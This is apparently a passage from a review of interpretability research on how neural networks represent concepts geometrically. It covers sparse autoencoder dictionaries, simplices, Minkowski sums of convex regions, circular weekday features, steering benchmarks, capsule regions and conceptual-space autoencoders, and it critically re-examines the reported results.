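a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c,

under three conditions:

1. The dictionary is overcomplete, so c is much larger than d.
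2. The directions are nearly orthogonal, so |dᵢ · dⱼ| stays below a small number ε for every pair.
3. The weights are sparse, so at most k of them differ from zero, and k is much smaller than c.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and among 32,000 random directions the largest cosine for any pair would be only about 0.2. Sparsity keeps these small overlaps from adding up to a large error. If eight of the directions are active in a vector, each with a weight of 1, the vector's dot product with one of them is 1 plus an error of about 0.1 from the other seven. If all 32,000 were active, the error would typically be about 6, which is too large to recover the weight from the dot product.

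A sparse autoencoder applies the hypothesis. It encodes each latent vector as a long list of weights, nearly all zero, and its decoder uses those weights to rebuild the vector from the dictionary, whose entries are called atoms. Training determines the atoms, and people name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. DINOv2 represents an image by 261 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each of 256 patches and five that belong to no patch. The autoencoder's dictionary had 32,000 atoms, with eight active per vector, and its reconstructions captured over 88% of the variance. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different atoms in each training run, so the researchers required every atom to be a weighted average of real latent vectors, which makes the results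 more stable.

Many of the atoms have a recognisable meaning. Some respond to the outlines of objects. Hundreds respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur, and are active only on four of the extra vectors. Others are easy to misread. One of the most important atoms for classifying rabbits is active everywhere except on the rabbit, and it stops being active when the rabbit is removed. Someone who looked only at where it was active would probably call it "background".

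Directions work best for concepts with two states. The standard example is refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline a request. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single direction is often enough to control such a concept. It is less clear what a single direction for "animal" would do, since moving along it would have to produce lizards as well as dogs.

### What does not fit a sparse dictionary

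Several results from DINOv2 fit the three conditions poorly. The atoms were more closely aligned than random directions would be. Three of them were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so not all the weights were sparse. Some pairs of atoms pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Within a single image, the patch vectors formed a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed position information.

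Some of these findings count against the direction account more than others. The weights in this autoencoder cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite atoms to describe the two ends of one axis, and we should expect opposite pairs if the direction account is right. The alignment between atoms could also come partly from the method. Latent vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so atoms, which have to be averages of those vectors, will too. Fel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The smoothness within images is harder to reconcile with the direction account, because a sparse sum of independent directions gives no reason to expect it. However, neighbouring patches usually show parts of the same object, so some smoothness would appear under almost any account.

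### Categories as simplices

A concept with several values may need a shape with several corners. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises how Park and colleagues extended the linear hypothesis to such concepts in language models. A contrast like male and female is still a direction, estimated from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". A property without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, is a vector with a definite length. A category with several members is the convex region spanned by its members' vectors, usually a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

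On this account, the line from "mammal" to "bird" is an edge of the simplex, so there are still directions, which are the differences between corners. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) adds that orthogonality reflects the hierarchy of concepts. For example, if the edge from "mammal" to "bird" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", moving along the edge changes the kind of animal represented without reducing the "animal" component.

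However, almost any set of up to 769 vectors forms a simplex in a 768-dimensional space, just as any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. The words "Tuesday", "gravel", "sonnet" and "kidney" would form one too. Vectors in a space with so many dimensions are also often nearly orthogonal by chance, as the random directions showed. The shape is therefore evidence of conceptual structure only if real categories fit it better than arbitrary lists of words do.

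Training can also produce a simplex for reasons that have little to do with meaning. In neural collapse, the class means become equally spaced and form a regular simplex. Later theoretical work derived a similar geometry for language models by treating next-word prediction as classification.

### Sums of convex mixtures

Fel and colleagues proposed a different kind of bounded region for DINOv2, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from archetypes, which are extreme examples such as a very rabbit-like animal or a pure brown. The archetypes fall into groups called tiles, perhaps one for kinds of animal, one for colours and one for depth. Each active tile contributes a convex mixture of its archetypes, meaning a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The latent vector is the sum of these contributions:

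x = Σ_{i in S} Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i,

where aᵢⱼ is archetype j of tile i and S is the small set of active tiles. The set of all sums of a point from one region and a point from another is their Minkowski sum, which gives the hypothesis its name.

For the squares of varying size and brightness, suppose the size tile has the archetypes "smallest" at (−1, 0) and "largest" at (1, 0), and the brightness tile has "dimmest" at (0, −1) and "brightest" at (0, 1). A square of size 0.5 and average brightness is a quarter "smallest" and three-quarters "largest", which gives (0.5, 0), and half "dimmest" and half "brightest", which gives (0, 0). The sum of these two points is (0.5, 0). The possible sums fill the region between −1 and 1 on both axes.

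Tiles resemble the domains in Gärdenfors's theory, although an archetype sits at a corner of its region and a prototype is usually nearer the middle. Unlike a direction, a mixture has limits. Nothing in the size tile lies beyond "largest", so pushing a vector past that point along the size axis takes it out of the tile. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why edits along a direction often stop working, or backfire, if they are too strong.

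Their main theoretical argument comes from attention. An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which are transformed copies of the image's vectors. The softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output lies inside the convex hull of the value vectors. A layer applies a linear map to each head's output, which turns one convex region into another, and then adds the results. The total therefore lies in a Minkowski sum of convex regions.

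This proof is correct, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires archetypes that many images share, but the value vectors, and therefore the corners of each region, change with every image. The transformer also adds the attention output to the layer's input and passes the sum through a nonlinear network, which may not preserve the structure. Finally, the proof doesn't depend on training, so it holds even for a transformer with random weights, much as the softmax readout makes every class region convex whatever the labels mean.

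### Direct tests on DINOv2

The hypothesis therefore depends on measurements, and Fel and colleagues report three. They present them as preliminary evidence that other geometries could also produce.

Fel and colleagues first compared two kinds of path between latent vectors. Straight lines soon moved away from the vectors of real images, while shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph stayed close to them. Graph paths step from one real vector to the next, so they stay close almost by construction. The result for straight lines is more informative, but it doesn't clearly favour the hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Fel and colleagues can reply that different images activate different tiles, and that a union of convex regions need not be convex, but straight lines would also leave the data if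 it lay on a curved surface.

They then rebuilt each image's patch vectors as convex mixtures of archetypes. About ten archetypes per image gave a lower error than the sparse autoencoder, but this method fits new archetypes to every image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten archetypes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and the best nine-dimensional flat space for the same image would always fit at least as well. The test confirms that the patches of one image vary in few ways. To support convex mixtures in particular, it would need a comparison with principal component analysis using nine components.

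Finally, the archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts for tiles, though archetypes for parts of the same object would also tend to be active together.

Even if the hypothesis is true, we cannot in general identify the tiles from the latent vectors of one layer. The region for the squares, which runs from −1 to 1 on both axes, is the sum of a size segment and a brightness segment. It is also the sum of two half-sized copies of itself, each with corners such as "small and dim" and "large and bright". Both sums produce exactly the same vectors, but only the first separates size from brightness. Fel and colleagues state this problem as a general result and recommend using attention weights and earlier layers to recover the tiles.

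### A ring of weekdays

The days of the week form a cycle, which neither a direction nor a simplex can represent well. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that cannot be split into one-dimensional parts. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles.

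Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with 51.4 degrees between neighbours. The angle identifies the day, and adding four days means turning by four steps, which takes Friday to Tuesday. But no single direction captures this arrangement. Along the direction that points at Monday, Sunday and Tuesday both score 0.62, so that score can't distinguish them. The ring also isn't convex, because the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days.

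The vectors for "weekday" can form a hollow ring while each day still has a convex region. A readout that assigns every point to the nearest day cuts the plane into seven wedges, and each wedge is convex. A convexity score for the seven separate days would therefore not reveal the ring, but the distances between days would. If the days are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday, while in a regular simplex the two distances would be equal.

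Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles. They changed a vector's angle from one day to another, rebuilt the vector and found that the model's answers changed. They concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes four days after Friday. This is much better evidence than a plot of a circle, but its interpretation is disputed. Feucht and colleagues contend in a 2026 paper that Llama handles cyclic concepts by ordinary addition. The model might compute 5 + 4 = 9, then convert the result into a day. In that case the circle would still affect the answer, but the model would do the arithmetic elsewhere.

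*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the days of the week lie on a ring. One of its experiments gives Llama-3.1-8B sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." It combines five degrees of confidence with all 21 pairs of days, both orders and 32 continuations, for 6,720 sentences. Pairs of days that are far apart are the most useful for distinguishing the two shapes. If vectors have to stay on the ring, a sentence about Monday and Thursday should land near Tuesday or Wednesday, even though it mentions neither. If the model mixes the two days instead, the vector should fall close to the centre. Distance from the centre could then represent confidence and angle the day, like positions along the spokes of a wheel.

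### A shape chosen in advance

A network can also contain a curved arrangement without using it, or use one that a linear probe can't detect. A small experiment with a text classifier produced both cases. The researcher reserved three of the 64 numbers in a middle layer and trained the network to place texts about countries on an inner spherical shell and all other texts on an outer one. Both shells have the same centre, so the label depends on distance from it, and no direction in the three numbers separates the classes.

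Training on the shape alone produced the shells, but the classifier hardly used them. Swapping an inner point for an outer one changed its score for "country" by only 0.02, because the other 61 numbers still contained the label in linear form. The researcher then added training terms that rewarded the network for responding to such swaps and penalised it when a linear probe could find the label. After this, the same swap changed the score by 3.5. The linear probe's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random text about a country above a random other text) fell from almost 1 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5, but the classifier remained almost perfect. Someone who relied on the linear probe would have concluded that the layer held little information about countries. A version with a helix in place of the shells gave similar results.

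### Which shape recovers a concept best?

Appapogu and colleagues built MAXBENCH to compare these shapes on equal terms. They say a concept's representation should be both complete and exclusive. A representation of animals, for example, is complete if it covers every kind of animal, not just mammals, and exclusive if it contains nothing but animals. They tested ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models. The methods assume five geometries: a single direction, a collection of directions from a sparse autoencoder, an affine subspace, a mixture of Gaussian clouds and a curve. An affine subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that need not pass through the origin. It consists of the points Lq + b, where the columns of L are its directions, q holds the coordinates along them and b is its offset from the origin.

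The test works by sampling. For each method, the researchers drew points from the shape it had found and moved the model's latent vector towards each point while the model answered an unrelated request. If the shape represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and many different ones. Another language model then graded the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request. A diversity score on the same scale measured how many members and subcategories appeared. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. These are the results for Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the concepts:

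| Method | Concept present | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single directions (two methods) | 0.34–0.63 | 1.14–1.42 | 0.68–1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Mixture of Gaussian clouds | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Affine subspaces (five methods) | 1.50–1.64 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

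Affine subspaces did best, mostly because of their position rather than their extra dimensions. Setting their offset from the origin to zero lowered their scores in all four models, while using 16 dimensions instead of one usually made little difference. For example, suppose every animal has a latent vector near (10, y), where y depends on the species. A line through the origin in the y direction has the right slope, but its points are at (0, y), far from any animal. Random points around the mean, with no preferred direction, beat both single-direction methods on one model but did much worse on the other three.

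The comparison also puts directions at an unnecessary disadvantage. The single-direction methods had no offset, and the sampling used a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of the points sampled along an "animal" direction would have fallen on the side away from animals. The results are good evidence that a direction without a location is a poor description of a concept with many members, but weaker evidence that such a concept needs many dimensions.

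The curve was tested mainly on the days of the week. The method averages the vectors for each day and fits a smooth closed loop through the seven averages.

| Overall score for days | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed curve | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Asking in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Appapogu and colleagues call the curve the best method for days overall, but on Llama it scored below all five affine methods. If the days form a ring, that would explain why the differences are small. Nearly every point in the ring's plane, even one well inside the ring, has an angle and so falls in the wedge for one of the days. Sampling from the plane would then produce all seven days about as well as sampling from the ring. A benchmark that checks only the model's output can therefore show that a shape is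 good enough to control a concept without showing that the vectors have that shape.

The exclusivity measure has a similar weakness. An answer gets a higher concept score for containing an animal, even if the sampled point also changed something else. The results also come from only one layer of each model and rely on a language model's grades, which do not always agree with human judgments, as Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge.

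### Regions that cover too much

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, fitted a bounded region, called a capsule, to each concept. A capsule is a cone around the average direction of the concept's vectors, cut off at a minimum and a maximum length. They fitted each capsule to 50 examples of the concept, then measured its coverage and separation on new data. Coverage is the share of new examples of the concept that fall inside the capsule. Separation is the share of points inside the capsule that belong to the concept when members and non-members are equally common. It is 0.5 if members and non-members are equally likely to fall inside.

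Average coverage was 0.943, which sounds like strong support for bounded regions. But a region fitted this way would cover most new examples of almost anything. The capsule has three limits (one angle and two lengths), each set by the most extreme of the 50 examples. A new example from the same source has a 1 in 51 chance of being more extreme than all 50 on any one limit, so it should fall inside about 1 − 3/51, or 94%, of the time. The same calculation predicts the coverage of the other shapes that Tang and colleagues tried:

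| Shape | Limits | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 3 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.583 |
| Cone | 1 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.578 |
| Ball | 1 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.568 |
| Range of lengths | 2 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.514 |

Coverage therefore reflects the number of limits and examples, and 50 unrelated pictures would give about the same figure. Separation is the informative measure, and it was between 0.50 and 0.55 for visual concepts. It was 0.507 in the language part of one vision-language model, so about 92% of the pictures without a concept also fell inside that concept's capsule. Separation was higher for words, averaging 0.786 for groups of related words in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

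These results are evidence against the idea that each visual concept occupies a single compact region of this kind, but not against bounded regions in general. A simplex or a wedge could fit more tightly, and the pictures contained many things besides the labelled object. For "stripes", the angles in one layer of the image model CLIP formed two separate clusters, so a single capsule has to enclose both clusters and whatever lies between them.

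### What each method would find in a ring

If seven weekdays do lie on a ring, the methods in this section would describe it in quite different ways:

| Method | Likely description of the ring |
|---|---|
| Difference between two averages | A line on which some different days coincide |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions that span the plane, or a separate atom for each stretch of the ring |
| Convex mixtures of archetypes | A filled polygon with days at its corners |
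| Affine subspace | The whole plane, including the empty centre |
| Capsule | A cone that fills the hole |
| Closed curve | The ring, if the researcher supplies the order of the days |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a sparse autoencoder can capture a curved surface. It captures the surface globally if a compact group of atoms spans the space that contains it, and locally if many atoms each cover one small part. Three atoms 120 degrees apart would be enough to capture the ring of days of the week globally, but none of them would stand for a day. Seven local atoms would be easy to name, one for each day, but their names would not show that the days form a circle. In both cases, people have to study the atoms together to find the ring, and someone who expects each atom to be a separate concept has no reason to do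 so.

The closed curve has the opposite limitation, because it can only confirm an order that somebody already suspects. Finding the shortest of the 360 possible loops through the vectors for the seven days would not show that the concept is cyclic, since any seven points have a shortest loop, including the vectors for seven unrelated words. The loop would be evidence of a cyclic concept only if its order matched the calendar or if it predicted where vectors for times between the days would fall.

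## Can a conceptual space be built in by training?

Fitting a closed curve to the weekdays requires a researcher to supply their order after training. Researchers can also supply structure earlier, by designing a network so that its latent space has the domains, regions or distances of a conceptual space. If such a network works, it shows that the structure can be learned, but this is no evidence that a network trained without the design would develop it. Because the design determines part of the result, only the rest can show what the network learned on its own.

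### One axis for each domain

*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) adapts the variational autoencoder so that every concept has its own place in the latent space. Each picture shows one coloured shape, and the pictures vary in four domains: colour (red, green or blue), size (small, medium or large), shape (square, triangle or circle) and vertical position (bottom, centre or top). Each domain gets one latent coordinate, and two spare coordinates can hold anything else. Every training picture has one label per domain, such as "green, medium, triangle, bottom".

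An ordinary VAE pulls the codes of all pictures towards the same prior. In the Conceptual VAE, each label has its own prior, a one-dimensional Gaussian on the axis of its domain. The network learns the mean and variance of these Gaussians along with its other weights. For a picture x with labels c, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c)).

The labels affect only the second term. For a green triangle, it pulls the code towards the "green" Gaussian on the colour axis and the "triangle" Gaussian on the shape axis. Rotating the code would spread colour over several axes and raise the penalty, so the labels provide information about the axes that is missing from unlabelled data.

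To classify a new picture, the model compares the picture's code with the Gaussian for each label and picks the label with the smallest divergence. In one trained model, the means on the colour axis were −0.77 for blue, −0.08 for green and 0.83 for red. If the encoder gives a picture a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.018 on this axis, the divergence from "red" is about 0.3, compared with about 23 from "green" and 74 from "blue".

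After training on 3,000 pictures, the model identified the colour and shape of all 300 test pictures, the size of 99% and the position of 97%. Shaikh and colleagues note that an ordinary image network could easily do this, and they use the task only to check that the Gaussians work as concepts. The separation was good but incomplete, because one of the spare coordinates also carried some information about size.

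The order of the concepts along an axis is more interesting, because the labels don't specify it. They distinguish orange from yellow but don't indicate that the two are similar. In a second dataset with seven colours, the means started at random positions and ended in the order blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green. This is the order of the colour wheel, cut between green and blue. A random order would have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the wheel, cut at any point and read in either direction. Shaikh and colleagues report the same pattern in several runs, with different colours at the ends, but don't say how many.

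This is probably because neighbouring hues have similar pixel values, so a decoder can draw them more easily from neighbouring codes. The model therefore learned the order of the hues from the pictures, not the labels. However, it could not join the two ends of that order into a colour wheel, because the design allowed only one coordinate for colour. Shaikh and colleagues accept that colour needs more than one.

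### Fewer labels per picture

Real pictures rarely come with a label for every domain, so Shaikh and colleagues added an "any" label for domains where the information is missing. On the colour axis, "any" stands for an equal mixture of the red, green and blue Gaussians, which lets a picture's code lie near whichever of the three fits the picture.

| Labels per picture | Training pictures | Size correct | Position correct |
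|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 12,000 | 95% | 92% |

Colour and shape stayed at 100% throughout. The model can evidently learn from incomplete labels, although training with one label per picture was harder and required extra weight on the labelled domain. But all three models had 12,000 labels in total, because the number of pictures doubled each time the number of labels per picture halved. The experiment therefore shows that the labels can be spread over more pictures, but it didn't test whether fewer labels would be enough. Each label also came with its domain, so the model never had to learn that "red" and "green" are alternatives while "red" and "large" are not.

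### Why a Gaussian counts as a fuzzy concept

In Gärdenfors's theory, a convex region has a sharp boundary, but many colours are only more or less red. A fuzzy concept instead gives each point z a degree of membership C(z) between 0 and 1. A Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² becomes a fuzzy concept if we scale its peak to 1:

C(z) = exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²).

With the learned values for red, a code at the mean of 0.83 has membership 1 and a code at 0.7 has membership 0.74.

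The counterpart of convexity is log-concavity. For any two points z and z′ and any p between 0 and 1, it requires

C(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ C(z)^p · C(z′)^(1−p).

If both points have membership of at least t, the right side is at least t, so every point between them also has membership of at least t. The points with membership of at least t therefore form a convex region, for any t. A Gaussian satisfies the condition because its logarithm is a downward-curving parabola.

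The weaker condition that these regions be convex can hold for two concepts from different domains but fail for their combination. Suppose "smallest" has membership 1 for the smallest square and 0.1 for all others, and "dimmest" works the same way for brightness. Each concept meets the weaker condition. If we multiply them, the smallest, brightest square has membership 0.1 in "smallest and dimmest", and so does the largest, dimmest one. The square halfway between them has only 0.01. Log-concave functions avoid this problem because their products are also log-concave.

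These concepts are convex by design. Every Gaussian is log-concave, so a model trained on arbitrary labels would also have fuzzy convex concepts, as with the softmax readout.

Even when the concepts are convex, the regions that the classifier assigns to each label need not be, because the concepts can differ in spread. The learned variance is about twice as large for red as for blue, so divergence from "red" grows more slowly with distance. At −5 on the colour axis, far beyond blue, the classifier would label a point "red" again, though ordinary pictures are unlikely to be encoded there.

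### Formal and quantum versions

The Conceptual VAE represents a concept as a product of Gaussians, one per domain, so it cannot capture correlations between domains. A banana, for example, may be yellow and sweet or green and bitter. If the colour Gaussian covers both colours and the taste Gaussian covers both tastes, their product also covers a green, sweet banana.

Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, restated the theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how things combine without specifying what they are made of. This allows the same definition of a conceptual model to cover both the Conceptual VAE and a quantum version, which the team presented earlier in *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023). In the quantum version, a picture becomes a quantum state and a concept becomes an effect, a mathematical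 object that can be applied to a state to give a number measuring how well the picture fits the concept. An image network first processes the picture, and then a quantum circuit with adjustable settings produces the representation.

Entanglement lets a concept link values in different domains, and the model can leave out domains that don't matter to a concept. However, correlated concepts don't require quantum theory. A Gaussian tilted across two axes is also log-concave, and the team's own example of a fuzzy banana links colour and taste in an ordinary conceptual space. The experiments used similar pictures of simple shapes and simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer. Tull and colleagues don't claim that quantum hardware gives an advantage or that the brain uses quantum processes. Their contribution is therefore mainly a more general definition, and it does little to show whether ordinary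 networks form conceptual spaces.

### Labels that fix regions but not axes

Wheeler and Natarajan (2024), in *Autoencoder-Based Domain Learning for Semantic Communication with Conceptual Spaces*, gave the network less information. Their autoencoder encodes each picture as two numbers and keeps a prototype for each label, a running average of the codes with that label. The training loss adds three terms:

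1. the reconstruction error;
2. a classification error, based on the similarity exp(−c·d²) between a code and each prototype at distance d;
3. a penalty for codes that lie very far from the prototypes of other labels.

Each label's region consists of the points nearest to its prototype, so it is again guaranteed to be convex. The labels don't determine which regions are neighbours or what the axes mean.

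On the MNIST handwritten digits, 4 ended up near 9 and 3 near 5, while each digit kept a distinct region. A plain autoencoder mixed 4, 7 and 9 together, and a plain classifier put 6 between 4 and 9. Wheeler and Natarajan found the axes hard to interpret and asked what could lie between a 4 and a 6. There may be no two qualities that arrange all ten digits, since the categories are unordered.

They then used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with four labels that combined male or female with smiling or not smiling. Smiling varied mainly along the horizontal axis and sex along the vertical one. Groups that shared an attribute were closer together than groups that shared none. This is weak evidence on its own, because four groups placed at random on the corners of a square would be arranged this way one time in three.

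The loss depends only on distances and reconstruction, so it does not favour these axes over rotated ones. The match may be specific to this training run, and repeated runs would show how often it occurs. Wheeler and Natarajan present their evidence as plots and decoded faces, without accuracy figures.

### Dimensions from unlabelled pictures and human judgments

Shape is a harder domain than colour because there is no agreed list of its dimensions. In *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017), Bechberger and Kühnberger proposed learning them with InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network whose generator receives a few extra latent variables. The discriminator has to recover these variables from the generated image, so the generator must give them visible effects. On MNIST, InfoGAN's inventors had found variables for digit type, rotation and stroke thickness.

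Bechberger and Kühnberger suggested keeping colour out of the shape domain by training on shapes of one colour or by penalising any correlation with known colour dimensions. Their paper reports no experiment. Its weak point is that they expect the variables to be interpretable on other data too. The objective alone does not guarantee that each variable matches a human quality, because a discriminator could recover a suitably mixed set of variables just as well.

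Bechberger and Kypridemou, in *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, started from human judgments instead. In an earlier study, people had arranged pictures of 64 unfamiliar objects on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. Multidimensional scaling, which places items so that their distances match given dissimilarities, turned the averaged judgments into spaces with two, four and eight dimensions. Bechberger and Kypridemou made 1,000 altered copies of each picture and fed them to Inception-v3, a trained image classifier. They fitted a linear regression from the classifier's 2,048 latent numbers to each object's position, then tested it on an object whose copies they had left out of the fitting. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the positions shuffled among the objects.

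The reported errors are puzzling because nothing about an unseen object can predict a shuffled position, so the control should do no better than always guessing the centre of the space. Yet its error in two dimensions was 0.33, against 0.44 for the constant guess. The errors for the guess probably sum the squared errors over all the dimensions, while those for the regression average them. If so, multiplying the regression errors by the square root of the number of dimensions puts them on the same scale.

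| Dimensions | Constant guess | Regression, as printed | Regression, rescaled | Shuffled control, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

After rescaling, the control does slightly worse than the constant guess, as expected. The real regression still beats both, so the classifier's latent vectors do contain information about how people see unfamiliar objects. But the improvement over guessing is only about 20–30%, much smaller than it appears from the printed figures, and extra dimensions no longer seem to help. The error on training pictures was also less than a quarter of the error on unseen objects, which suggests that the regression largely memorised its 63 examples.

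Human judgments constrain the distances in such a space but leave its axes free to rotate. Words can name directions in the space. Derrac and Schockaert (2015), in *Inducing Semantic Relations from Conceptual Spaces*, built spaces of films, wines and kinds of place from the words people used to describe them. For a word such as "scary", they fitted a direction much as TCAV does, by separating the films whose reviews used the word from the rest. Such a direction has a readable name from the start, but it reflects what people write about, which may differ from what they perceive.

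### Fixing the place of a single concept

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried to choose where one concept sits in the latent space and leave the positions of the others to training. Their small autoencoder receives a colour as three numbers (red, green and blue) and encodes it as a point on the surface of a sphere in four or five dimensions. A general penalty keeps the points from crowding together. Another penalty, 1 − z·v, applies to colours labelled "red" and pulls each one's point z towards a chosen direction v, the first axis.

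Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had this label. This is more supervision than it sounds, because the examples were repeated draws from just 512 colours. Pure red would have appeared about 188 times and received the label about 15 times. A dataset of varied photographs would not have this repetition.

In all 60 training runs, red ended up in its assigned place. The other hues formed a colour wheel around it, as they had in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier exploratory post on the same idea. In both cases, another label pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes, so the wheel did not arise from anchoring red alone. The order of the hues around the wheel was not imposed, but it was already present in the inputs, where the vivid colours form a ring around the line from black to white.

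Fraser and Wielopolski then tested whether they could remove red. Subtracting the red component from the codes on red's side of the space raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other listed colours unchanged. Deleting the first axis altogether raised the error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, which lies opposite red on the colour wheel and depended on the same axis. Anchoring had placed red on this axis but had not kept other colours off it. When they added penalties that pushed all colours away from the axis early in training, deleting the axis removed red and left cyan intact.

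These figures come from models chosen for how selectively the removal worked. Across runs, a measure of selectivity averaged 0.95 for subtraction, with little variation, but 0.86 for deletion, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Deletion would therefore be less precise in a typical model than in the published example.

### Beyond small datasets

The amount of data is only part of the difficulty. CelebA is fairly large, but Wheeler and Natarajan used two of its 40 attributes and learned a single domain. Shaikh and colleagues doubt that their supervision will scale, because someone has to list the domains and assign each label to one. They suggest learning the domains without labels or from text. Retraining on human similarity has worked at a larger scale, but it shapes distances without assigning domains to axes.

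Anchoring doesn't require a complete list of domains, but Fraser and Wielopolski had to change the strength of the penalties during training and found no fixed settings that worked well. They expect concepts to compete with one another as more are anchored, and propose testing GPT-2-sized language models later. In a transformer, information could also bypass the anchored layer through the connections that carry each layer's input forward.

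With realistic data, it is also less certain that an axis represents the concept its label names. The coloured shapes had independently chosen colours, sizes and positions, so a network could not use size to predict colour. In photographs, a network could match the label "smiling" by detecting visible teeth. Fraser and Wielopolski cite evidence of a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts at an intermediate layer. The units for those concepts may not respond to the parts of the input that people would expect. Testing the network on closed-mouth smiles and on people showing their teeth without smiling would show whether the axis tracks smiling or only visible teeth.
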